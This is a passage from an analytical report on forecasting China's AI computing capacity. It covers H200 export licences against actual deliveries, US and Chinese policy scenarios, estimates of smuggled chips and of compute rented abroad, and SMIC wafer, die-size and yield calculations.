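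The method is less reliable when a company reports revenue only by region. A Chinese firm can have its Singapore subsidiary pay for chips that go to Malaysia, so the region on the invoice doesn't show the owner's nationality or the chips' location. Customs records help with location, but AI chips often cross borders inside servers, whose declared value includes a lot besides the chips. Hong Kong also keeps its own customs records, which became important in 2026.

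### Two governments have to agree

In the first years of the export controls, a forecaster only had to predict what the US government would allow, because Chinese companies bought whatever was legal. Since 2025, a forecaster has also had to predict what the Chinese government will allow. The US froze sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. About half a year after the freeze, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another cut-down Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The regulators' stated aim was to promote domestic chips.

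Nvidia wanted to sell China the B30A, a version of its B300 with one logic die instead of two and about half the performance at half the price. President Trump rejected the proposal in November 2025. In December he allowed sales of the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. It counts as one H100e because it has the same logic die. The Commerce Department published the rule for these sales in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, sellers had to show that exports would not reduce supply to American customers, send the chips through independent testing in the United States, and screen the buyers. Chips that entered the United States on the way to China faced a 25% tariff.

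The rule also capped shipments to China at half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use. The Center for a New American Security estimated this cap at about 890,000 H200-equivalents. The cap rises or falls with the number of chips American customers buy.

Nvidia's top lawyer told a congressional committee that the Commerce Department shared its draft licence conditions with Nvidia, which collected edits from the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits.

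### What the licences allowed and what arrived

Licence volumes are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a legal power to publish some. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the department approved more than 879,000. The requests covered December 2025 to May 2026 and two products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. For the H20 licences of 2025, IFP says only that the quantities were limited.

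Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists Nvidia licences for 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD licences of about the same size for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and for the ride-hailing company DiDi. On those figures, AMD accounts for at least a quarter of the approved chips. The approved total is very close to the estimated cap of 890,000, but the cap applies to shipments, and for months hardly any chips were shipped.

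The records list the licences as "not shipped" as of 11 May, the date that J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report, gives for the underlying summary. By then, about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, Nvidia's revenue guidance for the coming quarter assumed no data-centre sales to China.

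China's import approvals were by now a tighter limit than American export licences. Beijing let in the first H200s in August under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two unnamed people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Another source said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. CNA also relays an earlier report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in all, for training only, because officials wanted companies to run their models on Chinese processors.

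We can check these numbers against Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 in mainland China in late October, three times as much as a year earlier. The earlier price was about $37,500 per chip, including the rest of the server. If Nvidia charged between $25,000 and $37,500 for each H200, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 to 96,000 of them. That is consistent with several companies having 10,000 chips each, plus some smaller buyers.

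The revenue figure doesn't fit 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because at that revenue they would have cost only $4,000 apiece. Kessler's testimony makes it unlikely that Nvidia had sold them in earlier quarters. Perhaps Nvidia doesn't book the revenue until the buyer takes delivery, or server makers in other countries bought the chips first, or the count of 600,000 is wrong. The revenue figure is much better evidence of how many chips Chinese companies had obtained by October.

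| Stage | Number of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Requested from Washington, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Approved by Washington | 879,868 | Hindustan Times |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | CNA, unnamed sources |
| Beijing's reported ceiling | under 200,000 | CNA, citing an earlier report |
| Consistent with Nvidia's sales, August to October 2026 | 64,000 to 96,000 | calculated from reported revenue |

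A forecast based on licences would have overestimated 2026 imports by a factor of around ten. The approved chips equal nearly half of the 1.8 million H100e that China held at the end of 2025, while 64,000 to 96,000 H200s add 4 or 5%.

### The position in December 2026

Shipments have stopped again, this time by the seller's decision. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its guidance. According to Financial Express, Nvidia has not explained the decision or said whether it is permanent.

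Chinese companies can still order a weaker product without a licence, the RTX PRO 5500 workstation card. *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent Order Over $35 Bln Of Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that the three companies ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, mainly for inference, and that all Chinese orders together exceed 6 million. Nvidia can make at most 3 million for all customers worldwide in 2027, and one source expected customers to get only 5 to 10% of what they requested. Deliveries should begin early in 2027.

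If the card scores just below the 4,800 threshold for Total Processing Performance, it is equivalent to about 0.3 H100e. Filling 5 to 10% of the three companies' orders would then add 45,000 to 90,000 H100e, and filling the same share of all Chinese orders would add twice that. The headline value of $35 billion is about twice what Nvidia earned in total from the H20, but it is a very poor predictor of what China will receive.

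Both governments could change their policies soon. In November, Washington added licence requirements for five more countries, aimed mostly at smuggling and at overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that Congress may add further export controls to the annual defence bill, which it expects to pass in December. But Trump and Xi Jinping have extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027 and expect to meet again in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

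### Forecasts for each policy

IFP dealt with this uncertainty by estimating, for each possible policy, the ratio of new compute that American companies would get in 2026 to new compute that Chinese companies would get. It expected American chip designers to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese designers the equivalent of 167,000. It also assumed that the United States keeps 75% of what American designers don't sell to China.

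- With no exports and no smuggling, the United States gets 5.17 million and China 167,000, a ratio of 31.
- If smugglers take 4% of American output, or 276,000, China's total rises to 443,000 and the ratio falls to between 11 and 12.
- If Nvidia may sell B30As and China buys 26% of the output Nvidia had planned, China gets about 1.3 million and the ratio is 4.0. It drops below that if Nvidia can't make extra chips for China and has to divert them from other customers.
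- If every American designer sells to China freely, China comes out ahead by 1.1 times in the most extreme case.

The ratio of 31 is much more sensitive than the ratio of 4 to assumptions about Chinese production. If Chinese factories make twice as much as IFP assumed, the 31 falls to about 15, because domestic output is all that China has in that scenario, while the B30A ratio falls only from 4.0 to 3.5. The ratios also depend on how computing power is measured. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) repeats the exercise for the H200 and gives a ratio without exports or smuggling of 21 if Nvidia's newest chips count at their 8-bit speed and 49 if they count at their 4-bit speed. Unrestricted H200 sales would have cut the ratio to 6.7 or less, and nearly to parity if Chinese demand was high.

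IFP argues against exports in both reports, but readers can use its arithmetic without sharing that view. By IFP's figures, an H200 is worth about 0.26 of a B300, so the 600,000 H200s said to be in Hong Kong equal roughly 158,000 B300s. Releasing them would almost double China's new supply and lower the ratio from 31 to 16, not counting smuggled chips.

The same approach gives a range for legal imports alone. The first row below uses the RTX PRO 5500 orders, and the last converts IFP's B30A scenario to H100e, counting each B300 as 2.5 H100e.

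| If in 2027 ... | Legal imports (H100e) | Compared with the stock at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| only workstation cards are on sale | 45,000 to 180,000 | 2 to 10% |
| Beijing also admits the H200s in Hong Kong | about 600,000 more | 33% more |
| sales instead reach the estimated H200 cap | about 890,000 | 49% |
| Washington and Beijing both allow the B30A | about 2.8 million | 154% |

Averaging these rows into one forecast would lose most of their information. Someone who thinks China is equally likely to get 100,000 or 700,000 H100e would publish 400,000, which matches neither outcome. With separate forecasts, a reader who disagrees about the politics can keep the chip calculations and change only the probabilities, as one forecaster has done for the H200. After the year ends, readers can also tell whether the forecaster misjudged government decisions or factory output.

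The method's weakness is that the forecaster has to think of the right policies. IFP's nine B30A scenarios vary how much of American output reaches China and whether Nvidia can expand production, but none covers the case where Washington allows the exports and Beijing blocks them. IFP did discuss Chinese import restrictions, but thought they would probably be short-lived or limited because domestic factories could not meet demand. So far it has been wrong about the restrictions, although Chinese companies did want H200s in large numbers, as it expected in December 2025, and sought 3.4 million chips.

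### A country that imports everything

The United Arab Emirates has no fab that can make AI chips, so forecasting its compute stock doesn't require estimating yields or wafer starts. It has needed American licences for advanced chips since the United States extended its controls to parts of the Middle East in 2023. The UAE's own government wants as many chips as it can get, so forecasters need to predict only the American government's decisions. Once chips are licensed, growth is limited by how fast builders can finish data centres and connect them to power.

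In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about 88,000 H100e. Each chip draws about 1.4 kW, so by Epoch's rule of thumb the whole purchase needs some 98 MW. The first phase of the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which its developers planned to open in 2026, has 200 MW, enough for about 71,000 such chips or 179,000 H100e. On these numbers the licence is a tighter limit than the power supply, so a forecaster should watch for new licences first. If the US government approved several times as many chips, construction would become the limit, and forecasters can track its progress fairly well with satellite images.

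American companies will own or rent much of the AI computing capacity in the United Arab Emirates, so the country's stock could grow very quickly if we count all the chips located there, but much more slowly if we count only those that are Emirati-owned.

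## How are smuggled chips and compute rented abroad estimated?

Smugglers don't report their sales as Nvidia does, and cloud companies don't disclose how much of their capacity Chinese customers rent. Analysts estimate both by collecting the known cases and scaling them up to allow for the rest. The scaling strongly affects estimates of the total compute available to Chinese companies. In ChinaTalk's count for the end of 2025, smuggled and rented chips make up 1.48 million of the 2.85 million H100e that these companies could use.

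### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI published the most detailed model of chip smuggling in April 2026. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimates the number of smuggled chips twice, once from evidence of diversion abroad and once from evidence of resale inside China.

The diversion estimate starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which Epoch compiled from indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of that compute.

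- Supermicro, about 141,000 H100e. US prosecutors unsealed an indictment in March 2026 against three people connected to the server maker Super Micro Computer, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of hardware went to a front company and that most of it continued to China, but they explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to the country. The company's co-founder, one of the three, has pleaded not guilty.
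- Megaspeed, about 111,000 H100e. This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's own inventory found about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch counts the missing 50,000. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that American authorities have opened a criminal investigation but announced no charges.

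Epoch then scales down these alleged amounts. It assumes that 50–100% of the Supermicro hardware and 0–100% of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, and subtracts roughly another 20% for false or exaggerated reports. At the midpoint of each range, these adjustments reduce the 282,000 H100e to about 153,000.

The last step is to divide the detected compute by the detection rate, the share of diverted compute that investigators or journalists have found. Epoch's median estimate of this rate is about 25%, which makes the total about four times the detected amount. The table shows how much the total depends on this rate.

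| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is true (H100e) | Total after the discounts (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 260,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The right-hand column simplifies Epoch's calculation but comes close to the published result, a median of about 530,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Raising the detection rate from 10% to 80% divides the total by eight.

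Epoch gives two 90% ranges for the rate, 10 to 80% in its main text and 10 to 60% in a note. The model probably uses the range in the note, which also gives a median of 24.5%. Under a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that could be wrong by a multiple, a range of 10 to 60% implies that median (√(10% × 60%) = 24.5%), while a range of 10 to 80% implies 28%.

Epoch based both ranges on research into how often tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%) are detected, not on data about chips. It expects a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The rate also depends on how people search. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that works from public records, identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, about 0.5% of the value in the Supermicro allegations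 alone. It also found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

Applying one detection rate to all schemes is crude, because a scheme worth billions leaves more evidence than one worth a few million. If investigators find half the compute in schemes as large as Supermicro's and a tenth of the compute in smaller ones, the total after discounts is about 500,000 H100e, not far below the 610,000 in the table. But smaller schemes then account for nearly half of the total instead of a sixth.

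Detection also takes time. In October 2026 prosecutors charged a Californian, Greg Lui, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* dates the shipments to 2023 and 2024. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. At that price, and with the usual eight chips per server, $300 million buys about 8,500 H100s. The case would add only 3% to Epoch's list of cases, but it came to light about two years after the shipments. Undetected cases are therefore probably more numerous for 2025 than for 2024, and a model that uses one detection rate for both years will understate how fast smuggling grew.

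### Counting the sellers

Epoch's resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. The method comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that is also the source of the 140,000 smuggled chips in ChinaTalk's figure for 2024. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in mid-2024 and spoken to 25 of them. CNAS assumed that the true number could be half or double the Journal's count, and estimated that 38 to 150 vendors each sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month.

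The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips a year per vendor, or about 118,000 chips in total. Multiplying the low ends gives 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

Sales per vendor are the weakest part of CNAS's estimate. In the news reports CNAS collected, vendors sold an average of about 200 chips a year, the bottom of the range it adopted. CNAS extended the range upward because journalists had reported single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, although it acknowledges that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders. If the average were 200, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 chips a year.

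A separate CNAS search of three Chinese online marketplaces supports a larger number. It found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives about 98,000 chips. Some listings may be fake, and sellers may advertise the same stock more than once. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. The total also covers stock on offer in December 2024, while the model estimates sales over a year.

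Epoch kept these ranges for 2024 but changed them for 2025. It widened the range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200 because journalists had published fewer counts. For the months when the H20 was banned, it allowed for much larger vendors because the Financial Times had reported one reseller moving almost $400 million of chips in that period. Epoch also assumes that the kind of vendors journalists can find handle about 82% of smuggled chips, and scales up its estimate to include the rest. The resulting median is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

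### Do the two sides confirm each other?

Epoch averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, and gets 660,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The result is still closer to the resale estimate because both distributions have a long tail of high values, and averaging random draws from them raises the median.

Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval. Its lower limit of 290,000 is higher than that of either estimate, which makes sense only if their errors tend to be independent. If the errors always moved together and the diversion estimate had 60% of the weight, the interval would be roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

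The cases that appear on both lists total only about 9,000 H100e. There may be a larger overlap between the Supermicro case and the Financial Times' finding that smugglers brought in over $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025, or about 44,000 H100e by Epoch's conversion. The newspaper mentioned Supermicro servers repeatedly, but Epoch can't tell how many of those servers were part of the alleged scheme. Overlap doesn't cause any chip to be counted twice, because Epoch averages the two estimates instead of adding them, but it does mean that they rely on some of the same evidence. Epoch's assumption that most chips go through vendors also relies partly on the diversion cases, all of which involved middlemen.

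The two estimates depend most on different guesses, the detection rate for one and the sales per vendor for the other, so their errors are probably partly independent. But the agreement between their medians, 530,000 and 700,000, is weak confirmation. The medians would have matched if the detection rate had been 19% instead of 25%, and Epoch had no data that could rule out 19%.

If the low end of the blended interval, 290,000 H100e, is right, most smuggling has already led to an indictment or at least an investigation. If the high end, 1.6 million H100e, is right, smugglers supplied more than half of the compute inside China.

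### Why the estimates differ

CNAS made an estimate for 2024, ChinaTalk extended it to 2025, and Epoch covered both years. The table uses Epoch's conversion of the CNAS figure to H100e, and the last column is calculated from the medians.

| Year and source | Chips | H100e (90% interval) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 0.76 |
| 2024, Epoch | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 0.94 |
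| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 1.44 |
| 2025, Epoch | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) | 1.71 |

Epoch's figures are higher partly because it assumes a newer mix of chips. For 2024, it assumes 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% for CNAS. For 2025, it assumes about half were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each equivalent to around 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk's figures imply about 30%. The evidence favours a large Blackwell share, since the Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after and widely available model, and the Supermicro indictment dates the diversion of B200s from April 2025. But the mix explains less than half of the gap for 2025, and Epoch also counts 30% more chips than ChinaTalk.

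New indictments can change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro news. Aqib Zakaria then raised the lower bound on smuggling in his simulation, which raised the median to 312,000. A 30% jump from one case suggests that his interval for 2025, the narrowest in the table, is too narrow. Epoch's diversion estimate is even more sensitive. Removing Supermicro from the simplified calculation above lowers the total from 610,000 to about 270,000.

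A new case may not justify raising the total this much. It could mean there is more smuggling than analysts thought, or that investigators have become better at finding it. Using a fixed detection rate assumes the first explanation, so the model adds four chips to the total for each one in the indictment. If investigators have become better, the forecaster should raise the detection rate when new cases appear, and the total should change less.

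The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases each involve one very large buyer, which also casts doubt on one CNAS assumption. CNAS modelled small vendors as the main channel and gave only a 20% chance that cloud companies buying in bulk were a second major channel in 2024. The same researchers were further off in CNAS (2023), where they guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year, or possibly a few thousand. If a third of the hardware in the Lui case moved in 2023, that case alone would account for nearly 3,000 chips.

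Between the two years Epoch estimated, the number of smuggled chips rose by two thirds, but their combined compute tripled because the chips were faster. If smugglers had brought in 280,000 chips again in 2026, all of them B200s, they would have added 700,000 H100e, nearly 50% more than in 2025. It is unclear whether they brought in that many. Epoch thinks the break-up of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow. Mainland prices for H200 servers tripled in the year to October 2026, which is consistent with a shortage of smuggled chips, but growing demand would also have raised prices.

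Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its dataset of chip owners on 30 April 2026, according to its changelog. Earlier versions left them out, but anyone who adds a separate smuggling estimate to a later version will count the same chips twice.

### Compute rented abroad

Zakaria calls remote access the biggest uncertainty in his count. His estimate of about a million H100e comes from a simulation that adds up known projects. The most important is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. He gives this cluster a range of possible sizes, does the same for projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and adds ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports. He then multiplies the result to allow for unreported rentals. The multiplier has the same weakness as Epoch's detection rate,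 since there is no count of hidden rentals to check it against.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, approaches the question from both ends and gets a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure adds up the rentals that journalists have reported. The upper figure starts from the 20 million H100e sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025 and removes what Chinese companies could not be renting:

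- Sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services bring the total down to about 16 million.
- Compute that cloud providers have set aside for America's leading AI developers brings it down to about 11 million.
- Sorting through the buyers that Epoch's data groups together as "Other" leaves about 9 million.

Nine million is therefore the total that anyone could rent, five times the compute located in China. Chinese companies could reach it only if they were the sole customers. King thinks they probably rent about 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. The reports are bound to miss some contracts, though, so ChinaTalk's estimate of one million is easy to reconcile with King's.

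Individual deals show how these totals add up. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100e. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Aolani Cloud will own and run a $2.5 billion cluster of about 90,000 H100e in Malaysia for ByteDance. Aolani said it was operating only about $100 million of hardware at the time. Counting such a deal when it is announced overstates the compute in use, possibly by a lot, until the data centre is finished.

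Analysts could also check estimates of rented compute by subtracting the compute inside China from the total Chinese companies need, if they knew that total. ChinaTalk's estimate of it is much too uncertain for this. The published figure of 2.8 million H100e leaves about a million for rentals, but the corrected figure of 1.4 million leaves none, because it is less than the stock inside China.

Chinese companies seem able to use the rented chips for large training runs. Zakaria doubts this because of the delay in communicating over long distances, but during training the chips exchange data mainly with others in the same data centre. The developer in China only has to send instructions and data and collect the results. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. One of ChinaTalk's readers suggested, more plausibly, that China's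 restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

### Access that can end

Rented chips belong to the cloud provider, and a Chinese customer loses access to them when the contract ends, so forecasters can't add one year's rentals to the next. If Chinese companies rent a million H100e in 2026 and a million in 2027, they have access to a million in 2027, not two million.

Carnegie says that Chinese customers have reserved much of the planned capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. Contracts that long make sudden commercial changes less likely. The rentals are also legal, so the crackdown on smuggling doesn't directly threaten them.

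Congress could extend export controls to cloud services. By May 2026 the House of Representatives had again passed a revised Remote Access Security Act, which would do this, according to the Carnegie Endowment. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate, and industry groups and foreign governments oppose the new one. If it became law, its effect would depend largely on how the government defined a restricted service and whether it could enforce the rule on foreign providers.

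The licence requirements that the US government announced in November for five more countries apply instead to shipments of chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. On that basis, the rule could slow the growth of data centres owned by other companies, but it would not take away chips that Chinese customers already rent or stop American cloud companies from adding more.

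By ChinaTalk's figures, losing all remote access at the end of 2025 would have reduced the compute available to Chinese companies by 36%. It would also have cut them off from many of their best chips, since the clusters in Southeast Asia contain newer models than China can buy legally or make. The effect of a partial ban is harder to quantify because nobody has published how the million H100e are divided between American and foreign providers. Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

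## How many processor dies can its fabs make?

Imported, smuggled and rented chips depend on what foreign companies make and foreign governments allow. Chinese-made chips depend first on how many logic dies SMIC and a few newer fabs can produce. None of them publishes the number, so forecasters multiply four estimates:

*working dies per year = wafers started per year × share used for AI dies × dies per wafer × yield*

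In his forecast of Chinese chip production, for example, Erich Grunewald assumes that fabs start 60,000 wafers a month on 7 nm-class processes, the most advanced that China runs in volume ("7 nm" names a technology generation, not a measurement). He also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of these wafers and uses half of its share for AI dies, or 270,000 wafers a year. If each wafer holds 80 dies and 47% of them work, this yields about 10 million dies, enough for 5 million two-die chips like the Ascend 910C. Grunewald's simulation, which varies all the inputs, gives a median of 9.4 million dies.

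Five million chips is more than three times the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Memory supply could explain the whole difference, because it limits finished chips more tightly than logic dies do, but the die estimate may also be much too high. Only one of its four inputs, the number of dies per wafer, is known with any precision.

### Dies per wafer

Fabs make AI dies on wafers 300 mm across. The usual approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

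*dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)*

where d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For the 910C's dies of about 665 mm², this gives 106 − 26 = 80. The true number is a little lower, because the dies need gaps between them for cutting and the outer rim of the wafer is unusable.

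This formula can also check published claims. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. But 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of this size, even if every one works. Patel and colleagues probably meant millions a year, as stated in Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. The same article credits SemiAnalysis with a forecast of over 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026, from half of SMIC's advanced output and a yield below 50%. At 60,000 wafers a month, half of three months' output holds 7.2 million dies, so 5 million working dies would require a yield of about 70%.

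### Yield and die size

The simplest yield formula assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random, independently of each other. A die then has A × D defects on average, where D is the defect density, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance that it has none:

*yield = e^(−A × D)*

At 0.138 defects per square centimetre, a 665 mm² die has 0.92 defects on average and a 40% chance of working.

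Defects tend to cluster, for example where a machine has scratched the wafer. Several defects on one die ruin only that die, so clustering leaves more good dies elsewhere. Murphy's formula, ((1 − e^(−AD)) ÷ AD)², allows for this by letting the defect density vary from place to place. In the negative binomial formula, (1 + AD/α)^(−α), a low α means heavy clustering and a very high α gives the Poisson result.

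The choice of formula matters most when a forecaster estimates a large die's yield from a small die's. Epoch AI gives an example, assuming that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin 9020 phone dies work. At the same defect density, the Poisson formula gives a yield of only 12% for an 800 mm² die. The table extends the example to Huawei's AI dies and to the other formulas.

| Formula | 137 mm² phone die (assumed) | 400 mm² die | 665 mm² die |
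|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 70% | 35% | 18% |
| Murphy | 70% | 38% | 22% |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | 70% | 41% | 26% |

For the largest die, the negative binomial formula predicts 50% more working dies than the Poisson formula. When dies average only about 0.1 defects each, all three formulas give yields within half a percentage point of each other.

Yield explains why Huawei moved from two 665 mm² dies in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950. If the large die yields 40%, the same defect density implies a yield for the small one of 58% by the Poisson formula, 57% by Murphy's and 55% by the negative binomial, so the choice of formula matters little here. At 58%, 83 of the 143 small dies on a wafer work, compared with 32 of the 80 large ones. That is about 55% more working silicon per wafer, mostly because of the better yield, although smaller dies also waste less space at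 the edge.

A wafer of large dies is therefore enough for 16 Ascend 910Cs, or about 12 H100e, and a wafer of small dies is enough for 41 Ascend 950s, or about 21 H100e. Shrinking the die helps more when yields are poor. If the large die yielded 70%, shrinking it would give only 24% more working silicon, but if it yielded 20%, shrinking it would give just over 100% more. Huawei's choice of smaller dies suggests that it expected poor yields on large ones. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also presents smaller dies and advanced packaging as the way for Chinese designers to reach reasonable yields.

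### How many wafers?

SMIC reports its total capacity, but not how much of it can make 7 nm-class dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that part at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call the estimate conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a much lower figure from the newspaper Nikkei, whose sources said in February 2026 that all of China made fewer than 20,000 such wafers and aimed for 100,000 within one or two years.

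Known demand fits the lower figure better. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. A wafer holds about 460 dies the size of the Kirin 9020, of which about 320 work at a 70% yield, so 40 million phones a year need roughly 10,000 wafers a month. For AI dies, Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* relays the bank's estimate of 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mostly for Ascends. The total of 17,000 leaves more than half of the 45,000 without an obvious customer. Timing may explain part of the gap, because 45,000 is the year-end capacity and new lines take time to fill.

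SMIC's accounts make an output of 20,000 advanced wafers a month easier to believe than 45,000. According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026), the company had revenue of $3.01 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and shipped the equivalent of 2.9 million 8-inch wafers, or about 1.3 million 300 mm wafers. TSMC seems to have charged around $10,000 for each wafer of Huawei's dies. At that price, 45,000 advanced wafers a month would account for 45% of SMIC's revenue but only a tenth of its wafers, while 20,000 a month would account for 20% of its revenue. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the growth in demand that quarter came mostly from AI chips other than CPUs and GPUs, which also supports the lower figure.

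This check depends on the price per wafer. *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*, an older Tom's Hardware report, says SMIC charges 40 to 50% more than TSMC for similar technology, but Zhao now complains of a big gap between SMIC's prices and those of the industry leaders. If SMIC charges Huawei only $5,000 per wafer, both shares of revenue halve and 45,000 wafers no longer looks strange.

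The expansion plans are easier to judge. According to TrendForce, SMIC's total capacity grew by about 49,000 wafers a month (300 mm equivalent) in 2025, when it had capital spending of $8.1 billion, and it expected to spend about the same in 2026. Most of that growth was probably in older technology, which is cheaper to build. On this budget, it seems possible to add capacity for 15,000 to 20,000 advanced wafers a month each year, but not 80,000 in two years unless other companies build a large part of it.

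A few other Chinese chipmakers are trying to make 7 nm-class chips. In *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, heise online expects the Hua Hong group to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that the government directed SMIC, Hua Hong's larger rival, to license its two newest 7 nm-class processes to Hua Hong.

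### Huawei's own fabs and imported equipment

Huawei could add more capacity than Hua Hong. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimates that a network of fabs under Huawei's control spent $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That is nearly as much as SMIC's total capital spending in 2025. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues were citing reports that these fabs together could produce more than SMIC within a year.

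This doesn't seem to have happened. In February 2026, TrendForce described PengXinWei, one of the main companies in the network, as a base for research and pilot production. It described another, Dongguan Guangmao, as still working towards chips more advanced than 10 nm. In August, Tom's Hardware still called SMIC the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7 nm-class logic. But the fabs have bought a lot of equipment, and a forecast that runs to 2030 should allow for the possibility that they start using it at scale.

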